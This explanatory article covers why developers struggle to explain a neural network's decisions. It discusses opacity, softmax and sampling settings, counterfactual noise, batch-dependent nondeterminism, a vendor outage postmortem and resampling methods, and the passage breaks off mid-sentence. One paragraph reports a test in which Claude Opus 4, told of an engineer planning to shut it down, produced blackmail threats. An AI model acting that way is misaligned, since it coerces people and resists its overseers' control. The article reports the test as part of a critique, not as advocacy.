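# Why a deep-learning system made a particular choice, and why its developers often cannot say

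## What it means to know why a deep-learning system decided something

Deep learning is a method of building software in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until a calculation gives good results on examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built this way, as are many systems that read medical scans or score credit applications. Each uses a neural network, a calculation in many layers, which developers also call a model. For any input, the network produces a probability for every possible output. A separate procedure then picks one output, and the system's "decision" is just that pick.

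When an applicant asks why the system refused him, its developers often have no answer that is both short and true, even though they built the system and can read every number in it.

### From input to output

A network consists of a great many small calculations. Each unit takes some numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. With two incoming numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, a common kind of unit computes

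$$h = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$$

The multipliers $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the constant $b$ are weights. If the inputs are 3 and 2, and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 1, the unit outputs 0.5, which becomes one of the next layer's inputs. Anyone can check the sum, but nothing in the arithmetic labels the result as "affordability", "risk" or anything else, and a large language model has billions of weights. The last layer produces the output distribution, the full list of probabilities for this input, which add up to one.

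Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and runs the network on examples for which the right output is known. It then computes a penalty, $L = -\log p(\text{right output})$, which is large when the network gave the right output a low probability. Calculus supplies, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty, and the training program moves each weight a little that way:

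$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this over many batches of examples. When training ends, the weights stay fixed and the system goes into use.

Developers choose the layers, the examples and the penalty, but nobody writes a rule that connects an applicant's income to a refusal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. This differs from older software such as MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed bloodstream infections. MYCIN worked from rules that its makers had typed in and could list the ones that had contributed to a given diagnosis, whereas a network has no such list.

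### What the developers lack

This predicament is usually called the black box problem, although developers can see what happens between a model's input and its output. They can print every weight and every intermediate value, and with enough patience they could redo the whole calculation on paper. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), grants that in a sense such networks "are not opaque at all". The standard description of the problem is therefore slightly inaccurate for developers. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, says that people see what goes into an AI model and what comes out, and that what happens in between can be a mystery.

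Developers lack a description of the network's calculation that is true, that a person can follow, and that would predict what the network does in other cases. Søgaard gives a toy example of a transparent model, which sorts coloured shapes. Its whole behaviour fits in one sentence: red cylinders and blue boxes get a 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders get a 0. Anyone who knows this rule knows why any given shape got its label. For a large network, the complete record of the arithmetic is true and predicts everything the network does, but no one can take it in. A person can easily understand a summary such as "It weighed up the applicant's finances", but could use it to predict almost nothing about the network's other decisions.

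A long explanation of a model's decision cannot always be shortened. Søgaard takes models that everybody agrees are transparent and adds one suspect property at a time to find out which one makes them opaque. He finds that size does, while continuous quantities do not, since people can follow plenty of simple models that use probabilities. He imagines a classifier that sorts film reviews by counting favourable and unfavourable words. For a 50-word review, the explanation might be that four good words outweighed two bad ones, and for a 100-word review, that eight outweighed four. As the reviews grow, the list of words that mattered becomes too long for anyone to hold in mind, even though each word's contribution remains clear. A short summary is possible when a handful of factors carries nearly all the weight, but he points out that often no such handful exists.

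Søgaard's definition of opacity concerns whether experts can say why a network behaves as it does *in general*. Even if a network is opaque in that sense, experts may still be able to explain a single output, such as a refusal that depended on one line of a form.

A neural network can also be useful when no one can explain its decisions. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, traces this idea to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who about thirty years ago saw a similarity between neural networks and Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running many random trials. A good record of accuracy can be a reason to rely on a network that no one can explain, but it doesn't explain the network's decisions.

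This kind of opacity is different from secrecy. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments may conceal how a system works to protect trade secrets or avoid scrutiny. Many people also cannot read code, so they would not understand the system even if its owner published it. The third source is machine learning itself, because its calculations involve far more variables than people can reason about. A refused applicant may face all three, while the developer faces only the third. A court order or a change of company policy can end secrecy, but outsiders who received the weights would still have the developer's problem of making sense of the calculation.

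### Three questions inside "why?"

In a hypothetical case, a lender runs a loan application through a network, which gives "refuse" a probability of 0.62 and "approve" 0.38. The lender refuses the application, and the applicant asks why. His question could mean three things.

The system picked "refuse" from that distribution because the lender's procedure takes the more probable output. A lender who sent every case with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 to a member of staff would have sent this one too. If the system drew its output at random in proportion to the probabilities, as language models often do, about 38 in every 100 runs on the identical form would end in approval, and chance would be part of the explanation for a refusal.

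Suppose the network gave 0.62 for this form, on which the applicant listed three addresses in two years. To find out why, the developer changes that entry to a single address, leaves everything else alone, and runs the network again. This time it gives 0.31. The address history made the difference, and the lender's procedure for picking had no part in it.

Training may have produced a network that treats addresses that way because the training examples were the files of past loan officers who turned away people who moved often. Studying this applicant's form, however closely, would not reveal that.

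Each question can be answered fully without answering the others, and each answer suggests a different remedy: changing the threshold, correcting the form, or retraining the network. Much of the confusion in public argument about AI explanations arises because people answer one of these questions when they were asked another.

Søgaard's two kinds of opacity correspond to the second and third questions. He calls a network inference-opaque when experts cannot say why it predicts a given output from a given input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its weights came out of its training data. He compares this to a doctor, who might justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the x-ray, or by saying that the symptoms match those of past patients who had the disease. The second kind of answer is less reliable for networks than it sounds. If a developer trains two networks on the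 same examples in the same order, but from different random starting weights, different examples will shape them, because how much an example changes the weights depends on the state of the network at that point in training. Changing the order of the examples has a similar effect. "It learned this from those files" may therefore be true of one network but not of another trained on the same files.

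### Causes, reasons and tests

In the invented case, the address history caused the refusal, but it may not be a reason to refuse anybody. A cause is whatever made the output happen, while a reason is a consideration that would justify it. Something can cause an output without justifying it at all. For example, one image classifier appeared to recognise horses but had learned to look for a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. The tag caused the label "horse" but was no reason to believe that the picture showed a horse.

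A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in a letter that his debts are too high, which might be a respectable ground for refusing a loan. If the developer halves the debts on the form and the probability stays at 0.62, the stated reason played no part in the outcome. I think most developers would agree that this is the more dangerous failure, because people see no need to check a reason that sounds respectable.

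*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* raises a related concern about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in decisions about defendants. It warns that tools that explain a score can make an uncertain number look justified.

A good explanation of one output must state what change would have altered it. "With one address instead of three, the probability of refusal falls to 0.31" does this, but "the network considered your credit history" does not. The explanation must also hold up when tested. The basic test is to change the supposed cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the output changes.

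Two entries on a form may each be enough to produce a refusal, so changing either one alone does nothing, and a developer who stops there will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing both together avoids this mistake. It is also too easy to find a change that flips the output, since filling the form with nonsense might do it, so the developer should try the same change on other applications. If listing fewer addresses lowers the probability of refusal across a few hundred similar forms, the explanation can help predict other decisions. An effect that appears only on this form may still explain this refusal, but it is no guide to the next one.

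### Is "black box" an excuse?

Some critics think the phrase exaggerates the mystery and gives developers an excuse. Justin Grandinetti makes a similar argument in the journal *AI & Society* (2026). According to OwnYourAI's *Beyond black boxes and the AI sublime*, a vendor's digest of his article, he wants to resist pressure from large technology companies to leave AI to the experts and not "look under the hood". He reads the code of common machine-learning models alongside technical definitions and critical theory. One example uses a linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, to relate ice cream sales to murder rates. The two correlate at 0.924, which misleads anyone who forgets that hot weather may explain both.

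In *The Black Box Myth*, published in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio (2025) objects to how the AI industry uses its own ignorance. He discusses a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and included emails in the prompt about an engineer who planned to shut the system down and seemed to be having an affair. The model produced blackmail threats, which the press reported dramatically, but Salvaggio considers that output inevitable given the prompt. He adds that we know models write what they do because of the data, and that we lack only the precise mechanism. *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, a forum post on AI policy, describes unknowability as a communication strategy for questions that companies would rather not answer with evidence.

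The critics' strongest example comes from health insurance. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone recounts how a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The health news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecasts, and patients lost coverage for care that their own doctors thought necessary. That target is a good part of the answer to "why did my coverage end?", and people can find it without examining the network.

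The objection is sound as a complaint about how companies talk, but reading the code of a large network would not dispel the opacity. The code sets out the layers and the training procedure. The same code run on different loan files produces a network that refuses different people, so the code alone cannot contain the explanation of a refusal. The explanation lies in the learned weights, which people can read only as numbers. In Grandinetti's examples, linear regression and decision trees, people can interpret the learned numbers directly when there are few of them, but not when there are billions. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, fault critics of AI more generally for depending on theories that come from earlier ideas of computation, and the hope of finding the rule in the source code looks like an example. Salvaggio's "it's the data" roughly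 answers the question about training, but it doesn't explain why the applicant's form got 0.62 and his neighbour's got 0.2.

The critics are still right that a developer who says "black box" at the outset has skipped questions that have answers. A sensible investigation starts with those questions. The developer retrieves the recorded input, the exact version of the weights, the output distribution and the procedure that selected the output, and works out how it was selected. Running the same input again then shows whether the output was typical or a fluke. Next, the developer changes the input, which takes little effort and requires no theory of how the network works internally. If those tests don't explain the choice, the developer can trace the internal activity, which is slow, partly because a single neuron usually helps represent many concepts. The developer can also ask a language model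 to explain its own choice, but should treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test. The training data usually come last, because the most direct way to check a claim about them is to remove the suspect examples and train the network again.

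## How a set of probabilities becomes one choice

The developer's investigation starts with the last step of the calculation, where the selection rule turns the network's scores into one output. This rule is a few lines of human-written code with no learned numbers, and a developer with the right records can explain it completely.

Suppose the lender gives the loan application to a language model and asks it to answer "approve", "refuse" or "refer" (pass the case to a member of staff). The network's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every token the model could write next. Assume each answer is a single token, with logits of 2.0 for "approve", 1.6 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "refer", and that every other token scores low enough to ignore.

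### Softmax, temperature and truncation

Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a number the developer sets. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.22, which add up to 13.56. "Approve" therefore has a probability of 7.39/13.56, or 54.5%, while "refuse" has 36.5% and "refer" 9.0%.

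The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing. The odds of "approve" against "refuse" are $e^{(2.0-1.6)/T}$, about 1.5 to 1 at temperature 1 and 2.2 to 1 at temperature 0.5. A low temperature widens the top token's lead and a high one narrows it, but neither changes the order of the tokens.

Many systems then discard the unlikely tokens, a step known as truncation. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.9$, "approve" and "refuse" together reach 91.0%, so "refer" drops out, and the system rescales the other two to 59.9% and 40.1%. With $p = 0.95$, "refer" would have stayed in. If the applicant asks why his case could not have gone to a member of staff, the developer can fully explain that the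 network gave "refer" a probability of 9% and that someone had set $p$ to 0.9, which excluded it.

The order of the two operations can matter as well. As La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, explains, top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature never reorders them, whereas top-p works from the probabilities, which temperature changes. At temperature 2, the example gives different results depending on which operation comes first:

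| Setting | Approve | Refuse | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 54.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 67.7% | 30.4% | 1.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0% |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 44.9% | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Greedy selection | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The network produced the same three logits in every row.

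### Picking one

Greedy selection takes the most probable token, so it approves this application every time. Software usually uses greedy selection when the temperature is set to zero, because the temperature formula would otherwise divide by zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how, in practice, outputs can vary even at this setting on a shared server. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1 without truncation, it refuses this application 36.5% of the time.

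Two applicants with identical forms can therefore get opposite answers solely because of the random draw. But the probability of "refuse" was 36.5% rather than, say, 1% because of the form and the network's weights.

A lender has no obvious reason to sample a decision like this one. The case for sampling is stronger with longer text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models perform worse when they are forced to generate tokens deterministically. But the advantage depends on the task. Earlier work that La Rosa reviews found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on multiple-choice problems. Common default temperatures are between 0.6 and 1.0.

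Above that range, the temperature can determine whether a model answers at all. La Rosa ran thirteen models with downloadable weights on school arithmetic problems and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because their text ran on until it hit the length limit or ended without stating an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Truncation recovered most of the loss. For each of these six models on each task, the best truncation setting brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7.

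Each model had the same weights and saw the same questions throughout, so a developer asking why one of these models produced gibberish should check the temperature before looking inside the network. The weights still matter, because they determine how much accuracy a model loses at high temperatures. Hermes-3 lost half as much as Llama-3.1-8B, which shares its base model but was trained differently afterward. The models were small and each task had only 50 questions, so the exact figures could shift, but drops of 30 points or more are too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

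A company that builds a product on a language model doesn't always control these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that in August Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k parameters from the main methods of its Python toolkit. They also record that requests that set these parameters can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October. A lender that uses such a model may have to ask the supplier how the system picked "refuse".

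### Separating the network's part from chance

There is another way to describe a random draw which makes the division of responsibility easier to see. Before picking, the system adds a separate random number to each logit, and then it takes the largest total:

$$y = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, which the second formula turns into Gumbel noise. At temperatures other than 1, $z_i/T$ replaces $z_i$. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard theorem that this procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the choice of token is no longer random.

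Suppose the noise comes out as 0.1 for "approve", 0.9 for "refuse" and 0.3 for "refer". The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.5, so the system refuses. The network scored "approve" 0.4 higher than "refuse", but the noise added 0.8 more to "refuse" than to "approve". The noise adds over 0.4 more to "refuse" than to "approve" in 40.1% of draws, which matches the probability of "refuse" after top-p removed "refer".

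The developer can now ask what would have happened to this applicant with the same noise but a different form. If listing one address instead of three changes the logits to 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2, the totals become 2.7, 2.3 and 0.5, and the system approves. Running the corrected form with new noise would be a weaker test of this case, because the approval might come from the noise instead of the correction.

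For a one-word answer, the developer only has to save three random numbers. For longer text, Chatzi and colleagues note that reusing the random seed, the number that starts the generator, isn't enough when an edit changes how many tokens precede a given point, because the tokens after it then get different random numbers than before. Their method saves the state of the generator at every token and recreates the random numbers from it, which takes far less memory than storing one for each word in the vocabulary.

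When nobody saved the noise, a developer can still construct noise that would have produced the recorded text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does this for students' essays, which no model wrote. At each position, the algorithm draws a noise value for the recorded token that is large enough to lift it above the highest logit. It then draws values for all the other tokens, capped so that none overtakes the recorded one. Replaying the noise with a new instruction gives a revised essay that stays close to the original. In an investigation, however, the constructed noise is only one of many possibilities and may differ from the noise that was actually drawn.

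Ravfogel and colleagues used the same idea to test edits to a model's internal workings. After each edit, they regenerated sentences with the inferred noise and found unintended side effects. For example, edits that targeted gender also altered completions unrelated to gender.

They acknowledge that the method has a limit, because different samplers can produce the same probabilities and still give different answers about what would have happened. A more familiar sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and looks up where it falls, with "approve" covering 0 to 0.545, "refuse" 0.545 to 0.910 and "refer" the rest. A draw of 0.56 gives "refuse". If an edit to the form moves the probabilities to 57% approve, 40% refuse and 3% refer, the same draw falls under "approve", so under this sampler the edit would have changed the refusal to an approval.

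The Gumbel sampler implies the opposite. The edit raised "refuse" from 36.5% to 40%, a larger proportional gain than "approve" had, so if the sampler picked "refuse" before, it must pick it again. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability and consider it an advantage of the method, although they warn that top-k and top-p can break it. Stability makes the answers tidier, but they may still be wrong for a system that used the lookup method, so a developer has to replay the sampler the system actually used.

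Some of the randomness in deployed models now comes from a secret key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), when two words would do equally well, the choice is ordinarily "settled by a random number". In watermarked text, the key and the few preceding words determine that number, so someone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote the passage. In principle, they could also recompute the random numbers behind a disputed output. With ordinary sampling, those numbers are lost unless someone saves them.

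### From one token to a whole text

A language model repeats this procedure for every token it writes, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. If a text has 500 tokens and the model gave each one a 99% probability when picking it, the probability of that exact text is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Nearly every long output is improbable in this sense, including ordinary ones.

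The exact wording of a letter can have a low probability even if a refusal was likely, because thousands of other wordings might have carried the same refusal. Most of the draws in a letter are between near-synonyms, such as "overcast" and "grey" in Anthropic's example of a sentence about cold weather. But the sampler works only from probabilities, so it would draw between "approve" and "refuse" in the same way, whatever the stakes.

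An early draw can also decide much of what follows. Chatzi and colleagues imagine a model that names blue as its favourite colour and then mentions the sea. If it had drawn purple, it would have needed a different explanation, perhaps one about lavender. Similarly, if a model writes "refuse" before giving a justification, the justification depends on a word that chance may have picked. A developer who checks the probabilities token by token may find that the text was close to certain except at one or two points, and can focus on those points when asking why the model wrote what it did. In an agent, a token drawn at one of those points can trigger an action in other software.

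Greedy selection removes the random draws, but it doesn't always find the most probable text, because it picks the most probable token one step at a time. Suppose the first word is "we" with a probability of 60% or "your" with 40%. The best continuation has a probability of 50% after "we" and 90% after "your". Greedy selection starts with "we" and produces a text with a probability of 30%, missing the one that starts with "your", which has 36%. A developer therefore shouldn't describe the result as the answer that the network rated highest.

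### Thresholds, search and gradual choices

In many systems that make decisions about people, a classifier produces a probability, and a threshold turns it into an action without any sampling. The threshold usually reflects how serious each kind of mistake is. If lending to someone who defaults costs the lender five times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid, and the probabilities are accurate, refusing is cheaper whenever the chance of default exceeds one in six. An applicant with a 17% chance of default is then refused and one with a 16% chance is approved, mainly because of where the lender set the threshold.

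With a threshold, temperature can change the decision, which it cannot do under greedy selection. If the lender in the running example approves only when "approve" reaches 60%, the application fails at temperature 1, where "approve" gets 54.5%, and passes at temperature 0.5, where it gets 67.7%. The ranking and everything the network computed from the form are the same in both cases.

Game-playing systems put a search between the network and the choice. The best-known example is AlphaGo, the Go program from the company DeepMind, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. One of its networks gave each possible move a probability, based on how strong human players move, and another estimated who would win from a given position. The program then explored possible continuations many thousands of times. At each point it followed the move with the highest value of

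$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations tried so far after move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $n(a)$ counts how often the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely, but it shrinks as the search tries them, so that results gradually count for more. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

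Commentators first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake. DeepMind put the chance that a human player would have chosen it at about one in ten thousand. Sampling from the first network's probabilities would almost never have produced the move, but the search chose it because the continuations it tried afterward came out well. Developers can show which replies the program examined, how often, and with what estimated results. But many of those estimates also came from a network, and developers can't tell from the search record why that network rated a position as good.

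Diffusion language models start with blanks and fill them in over many passes, rather than choosing each word in order at a single moment. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, examined a small diffusion model that took 64 passes. They trained it to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and tracked the probability of its final answer at each pass. They dated the choice to the first pass after which that probability stayed above 50%.

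The probability stayed high from the first pass when the model answered "Yes", but began barely above 50% and fell slightly towards the end when it answered "No". The model was strongly biased towards "Yes", so its "No" answers were narrowly decided, which the finished text would not show. This was one small model on one task, but the measurement matters for any system that works this way, because the developer has to establish when an answer became likely before asking why.

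### What the probabilities do not mean

The softmax formula does not justify reading the 54.5% on "approve" as the system's confidence that the applicant deserves a loan. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the figure to 67.7% without any new information about him.

What the probability estimates depends on how the network was trained. If it learned from the files of past loan officers, the probability at temperature 1 is an estimate of what those officers would have decided, which may differ a good deal from the chance that the applicant repays. A language model's probabilities start out as estimates of which token comes next in text people have written, so a common mistake can get a high probability.

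A token's probability can also differ from the probability the network gives to the claim the token expresses. If "overcast" and "grey" each get 45%, the network has put 90% on a cloudy sky, though no single word has more than 45%. After "Your debts are too", the word "high" may get 98%, mostly because few other words fit. The earlier words have already made the claim, so the 98% is no evidence that the debts are high or that they had anything to do with the refusal.

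A classifier's probabilities sometimes match how often it is right. To check, a developer can collect every answer to which the classifier gave a probability of about 90% and count how many were right. If the share is close to 90%, the classifier is well calibrated at that level, and a lender can sensibly base a threshold on its output. But changing the temperature will generally spoil the calibration. Calibration is also an average over many cases, and doesn't show why the classifier gave any one answer. The horse classifier, for example, could have been well calibrated as long as the copyright tags stayed on the pictures.

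### When the selection step is at fault

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that ran the models. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. After a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its machines, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

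The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so those probabilities did not reflect what the network had learned. Some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and others got obvious syntax errors in code.

The third was in the selection step. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to risk errors only among the least likely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, and it could drop the most probable token.

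In the loan example, this fault would remove "approve" before the draw. The probability of "refuse" would rise to 80.2% and that of "refer" to 19.8%, so even greedy selection would choose "refuse". The network's own output would still rank "approve" first, so a developer who studied the network to explain the refusal would be looking in the wrong place. To find the fault, the developer would need more than a log of the final token: the logits from before truncation and a list of the tokens that survived it.

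Anthropic had encountered a related problem in December 2024, when its software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so each could rank a different token highest, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the account gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

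The company confirmed the top-k fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September, about ten days after it went live. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The routing fault lasted longer, from 5 August until the first repair on 4 September.

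Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. The early complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback, and the three faults overlapped, with different symptoms on different platforms. The company's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated bad token. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The top-k fault was also hard to reproduce. It depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

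## Checking whether the output can be reproduced

After learning how the system picked the output, the developer runs the same input again. This requires a full record of the original run, and most of that information is lost unless someone arranged in advance to save it.

When a product uses a language model, the applicant's form is only part of the input. The rest includes hidden instructions that the company places before the user's text, earlier messages, and any documents the software has fetched. If the lender saved only the form and someone has since reworded the instructions, the developer will unknowingly rerun the model on a different input. The record also needs the exact model version, because a name like "latest" may refer to different weights next month. Without the selection settings, the developer can't tell whether "refuse" had a 36.5% chance of being chosen or, after truncation,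 a 40.1% chance.

Without the random seed, a developer can still estimate how often the system refuses this form, but can't repeat the draw that refused this applicant. The log should also record the token probabilities. Anyone with the weights can recompute them, but the supplier may have retired the model. And if a software fault distorted the probabilities that day, as happened at Anthropic in August 2025, recomputing them on repaired software would hide the fault. If the model looked up a credit file through another program, the log needs a copy of the file as it was then, because a rerun would fetch today's version. The log should also record the chips and the software version, since either can change the last digits of a calculation.

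### Why greedy selection still varies

Even with all of this saved and the temperature at zero, the rerun may not match, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a network's logits depend on an enormous number of sums, so the order of addition can shift them slightly.

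The order in which the chip adds numbers depends on the batch, the group of requests that the server handles together. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and adds up the parts afterwards. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which the applicant can't see and the lender usually doesn't record. Many engineers blamed differences in output on the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel cores finish their work, but Thinking Machines found that this is mostly wrong. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result, and in the operations that run a language model, the order of addition doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

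In the experiment behind this account, from September 2025, Horace He and his colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then, for Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Rounding can change the choice only where two tokens are nearly tied, but each later token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can lead to a different text.

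They fixed this by rewriting the operations so that numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. The new operations were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement.

Serving software soon adopted it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes an option for it in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The option slows SGLang down by 34% on average. In one test, 50 trials produced as many as 18 different outputs with the option off and only one with it on. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable too. At launch, the option didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights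 for each token, or models spread over more than two chips. vLLM, which Thinking Machines had built its demonstration on, has a similar option. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested it on one small model and found that it made repeated runs identical.

LMSYS recommends the option mainly for debugging, which suits an investigation. But if the original request ran in the ordinary mode, a rerun in the repeatable mode gives a stable answer that may differ from the one the applicant received.

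### Counting reruns

When exact repetition fails or isn't enough, the developer can run the same input many times and count the results, which is called resampling. This is hardly necessary for a one-word answer, because the developer can read the probability of "refuse" directly. But many models write several hundred words of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The probability of a refusal is then a sum over every chain of thought the model might have written. There are too many to add up, so the developer estimates the probability by resampling.

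If the true probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a refusal with a 36.5% chance, 100 runs will usually give a rate within about nine percentage points of the true one, and 1,000 runs within three. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Rare outputs are better reported with a range. Eight "New York City" texts in 1,000 is 0.8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 1.6%. That range is still a little too narrow here, because at temperature zero the variation came from batching, and requests in the same batch may round the same way. A quieter server could also give a different percentage.

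Someone also has to decide which outputs count as the same. A program that compares characters would count the 80 biographies of Feynman as 80 different outputs, even though "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are compatible descriptions of where he was born. For the loan, the developer would count distinct decisions and ignore the wording of the letters.

A system may have produced an output even if its developers cannot reproduce it. Suppose a customer complains of an abusive reply that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. The probability that it never appears in 1,000 reruns is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. A developer who sees nothing in those reruns can conclude only that the chance is probably below 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, the developer would need about 30,000 runs. Yet a service that handled a million such requests a day would produce about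 100 of these replies in that time.

### Finding where the outcome became likely

Reruns from the beginning show how likely a refusal was before the model had written anything. The developer can also keep the first part of the recorded text, let the model continue from there many times, and then repeat this from a later point. If refusals make up 40% of the reruns from the start, 45% of those after the third sentence and 95% of those after the fourth, the fourth sentence is the one to examine.

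In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 token by token. At every position in an answer, they forced the model to write each token that had at least a 5% chance and collected 30 continuations for each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, then weighted those answers by the probability of each path. Analyzing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

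One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", the start of Mia Sara, who was born on the same date in a different year, and from then on almost all continuations gave the wrong answer. The researchers' statistical test found at least one such sudden shift in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43% of answers to general-knowledge questions, and in none of those to a coin-flip puzzle. Some shifts came at trivial tokens, as in an arithmetic problem where the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

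Thirty continuations is a small sample. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this turbulence was real by collecting more. It used two models with eight billion weights each on 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations for each likely token or sentence and up to 1,000 on two of the questions. The main dataset came to 1.77 billion tokens. With more samples, most of the jumps smoothed out, leaving long flat stretches with a few sharp changes. The error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as it should if it comes only from counting too few runs. The collapse at "Mia" is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a developer with 30 reruns per point should ignore a ten-point wobble. Testing only every sixteenth token to save money is also unsafe, because in this study it mostly missed the sharp changes.

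Whole sentences are easier to interpret than tokens. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-weight reasoning model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else in its place. Often the replacement only rephrased the original, so they counted just the cases where its meaning differed. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

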